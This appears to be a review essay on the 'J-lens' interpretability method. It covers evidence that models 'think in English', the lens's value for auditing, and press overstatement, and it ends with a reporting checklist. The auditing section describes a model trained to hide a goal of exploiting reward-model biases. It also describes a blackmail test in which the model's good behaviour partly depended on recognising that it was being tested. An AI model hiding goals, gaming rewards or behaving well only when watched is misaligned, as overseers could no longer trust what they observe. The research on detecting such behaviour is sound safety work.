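Gurnee and colleagues asked a model in Chinese for the opposite of "small". The J-lens readouts contained the English words "big" and "bigger" as well as the Chinese answer. When they replaced the directions for "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer", the model answered with the Chinese word for "long". The researchers suggest that the model in some sense "thinks in English" in its middle layers.

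In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda doubts this because the top-k list may be biased toward English tokens and the directions for "big" and its Chinese equivalent may be similar. He still thinks the results suggest that the model represents things in English by default, though he suspects that Chinese models use a mixture.

Similar directions are a problem for the swap too. If the English and Chinese directions overlap, swapping "big" for "long" also partly swaps the Chinese words. A tester could repeat the experiment with the French words "grand" and "long". If the French swap worked equally well, English would have no special role. The language of the fitting texts could also affect which words appear.

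The logit lens doesn't have to be fitted on a chosen set of texts, but according to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, earlier work found that its readouts are biased toward some tokens. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) offers stronger evidence than the logit lens alone because it also uses patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. When the target language was Norwegian Nynorsk, the total probability of English function words rose from 0.012 at layer 16 to 0.47 at layer 22, then fell to 0.03 by layer 33. When the target was Russian, the probability of Cyrillic tokens stayed at 0.10 or below through layer 23 and reached 0.97 by layer 33. Patching mostly gave the same onset layers as the logit lens.

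A constant bias toward English tokens wouldn't easily explain this rise and fall, and patching doesn't depend on a lens. The results are good evidence that this model leans toward English output in its middle layers before it settles on another language. But function words like "the" and "of" tell us little about how the model represents "big". For the Chinese prompt, the evidence supports saying that English words for the answer appear in the readouts and that changing their directions changes the answer. The concept may be neutral between languages, with an English word as its closest label.

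### How much should an auditor trust the J-lens?

Nanda expects the J-lens to be moderately useful for auditing Google's Gemini models, mainly as a source of hypotheses. He doesn't expect it to flag everything important, and he expects many false positives, "whether from errors of the method or our misinterpretation of it". An average Jacobian is a crude way to find a concept's direction, and many concepts have no single token. If the lens suggested that a model had silently recognized a test, he would think it moderately more likely that the model had. In a reader's preregistered test, the lens didn't beat word counts by the required margin, which also supports using it more to suggest hypotheses than to confirm them.

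A readout that suggests the right hypothesis can save an auditor a lot of time, even if the auditor then needs another method to test it. Nanda writes that he wouldn't have thought of the prompt injection explanation on first reading the transcript.

To support using the J-lens for auditing, Gurnee and colleagues applied it to a model that other researchers had trained to exploit biases in reward models, the systems that score answers during training, and to hide this goal. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the J-lens's top 25 tokens at the start of the model's replies, even on unrelated requests such as multiplying 17 by 23. They never appeared in a comparison model without the hidden goal, and the logit lens showed neither word in the model that had it. This is strong evidence that the goal leaves a trace the J-lens can read. But Gurnee and colleagues already knew the goal and which two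 words to count. An auditor who didn't know the goal would have to notice those words among ordinary ones such as "assistant" and "chat".

Gurnee and colleagues also used the lens on a scenario that tempts Claude Sonnet 4.5 to blackmail an executive. When they removed 28 directions related to tests and fiction, the model called the scenario a test in 3 percent of runs, down from 71 percent, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from 0. They conclude that recognizing the test was one cause of the model's good behavior, but not the only one, since the model still refused in most runs. Nanda is more cautious, because removing the directions may simply suppress the related words.

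Gurnee and colleagues agree with Nanda that an auditor needs other methods besides the J-lens. They point out that a well-practiced harmful behavior might bypass the representations the lens reads, and that a plan might depend on a concept with no one-token name. It is less clear how much a single alarming readout should count. To find out, someone could measure how often words like "fraud" and "secretly" appear in readouts from transcripts where nothing is wrong.

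### From paper to headline

The paper describes a readout as a list of words that a vector disposes the model to say, on average across contexts. In its summary for general readers, Anthropic writes that "we can read some of these hidden thoughts directly" and that the model has a word in the J-space "on its mind". Anthropic also calls the J-lens an imperfect tool there. "Some" is fair, but "directly" is harder to defend because the lens replaces many layers with one averaged matrix, and a person then has to interpret the resulting words.

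Martindale's (2026) headline, *Anthropic says it can read Claude's 'thoughts'*, drops "some". It keeps the attribution to Anthropic and puts "thoughts" in quotation marks, so it is more careful than it could have been.

Qualifications can disappear in research papers too. *Measuring Mechanistic Uncertainty in Large Language Models via Causal Robustness* (2026) says that Gurnee and colleagues "discovered a global workspace of concepts". Gurnee and colleagues wrote that the representations they found have many of the functions of the brain's global workspace but only some of its architecture. However, their title encourages the stronger reading because it says without qualification that these representations form a global workspace.

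The essay *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall* complains that "the difference between press releases and research is getting thinner and thinner". This is partly fair, since the paper's introduction also calls the method a window into a model's "thought processes". But the paper reports failures and limits at length, which press releases rarely do. The essay mainly objects to using the J-space to track consciousness, and results about how well a lens detects Mars can't settle whether that use is justified.

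### A reporting checklist

A report of a lens test should include:

- the model, the lens, the fitting texts, the layers, the readout position, k and the accepted words
- how many prompts the tester wrote, how many they dropped, and why
- successes as a share of all readouts, including the unreadable ones
- the rate of false hits with shuffled targets or decoys
- the baselines' results on the same prompts, with the number of prompts on which only one lens succeeded
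- whether each example is typical, random or chosen to illustrate a point
- for a claim that a concept is absent, a case where the lens did show it
- for a claim that the model uses a concept, the intervention and its controls
- for a claim about thinking, the specific ability that the tester measured
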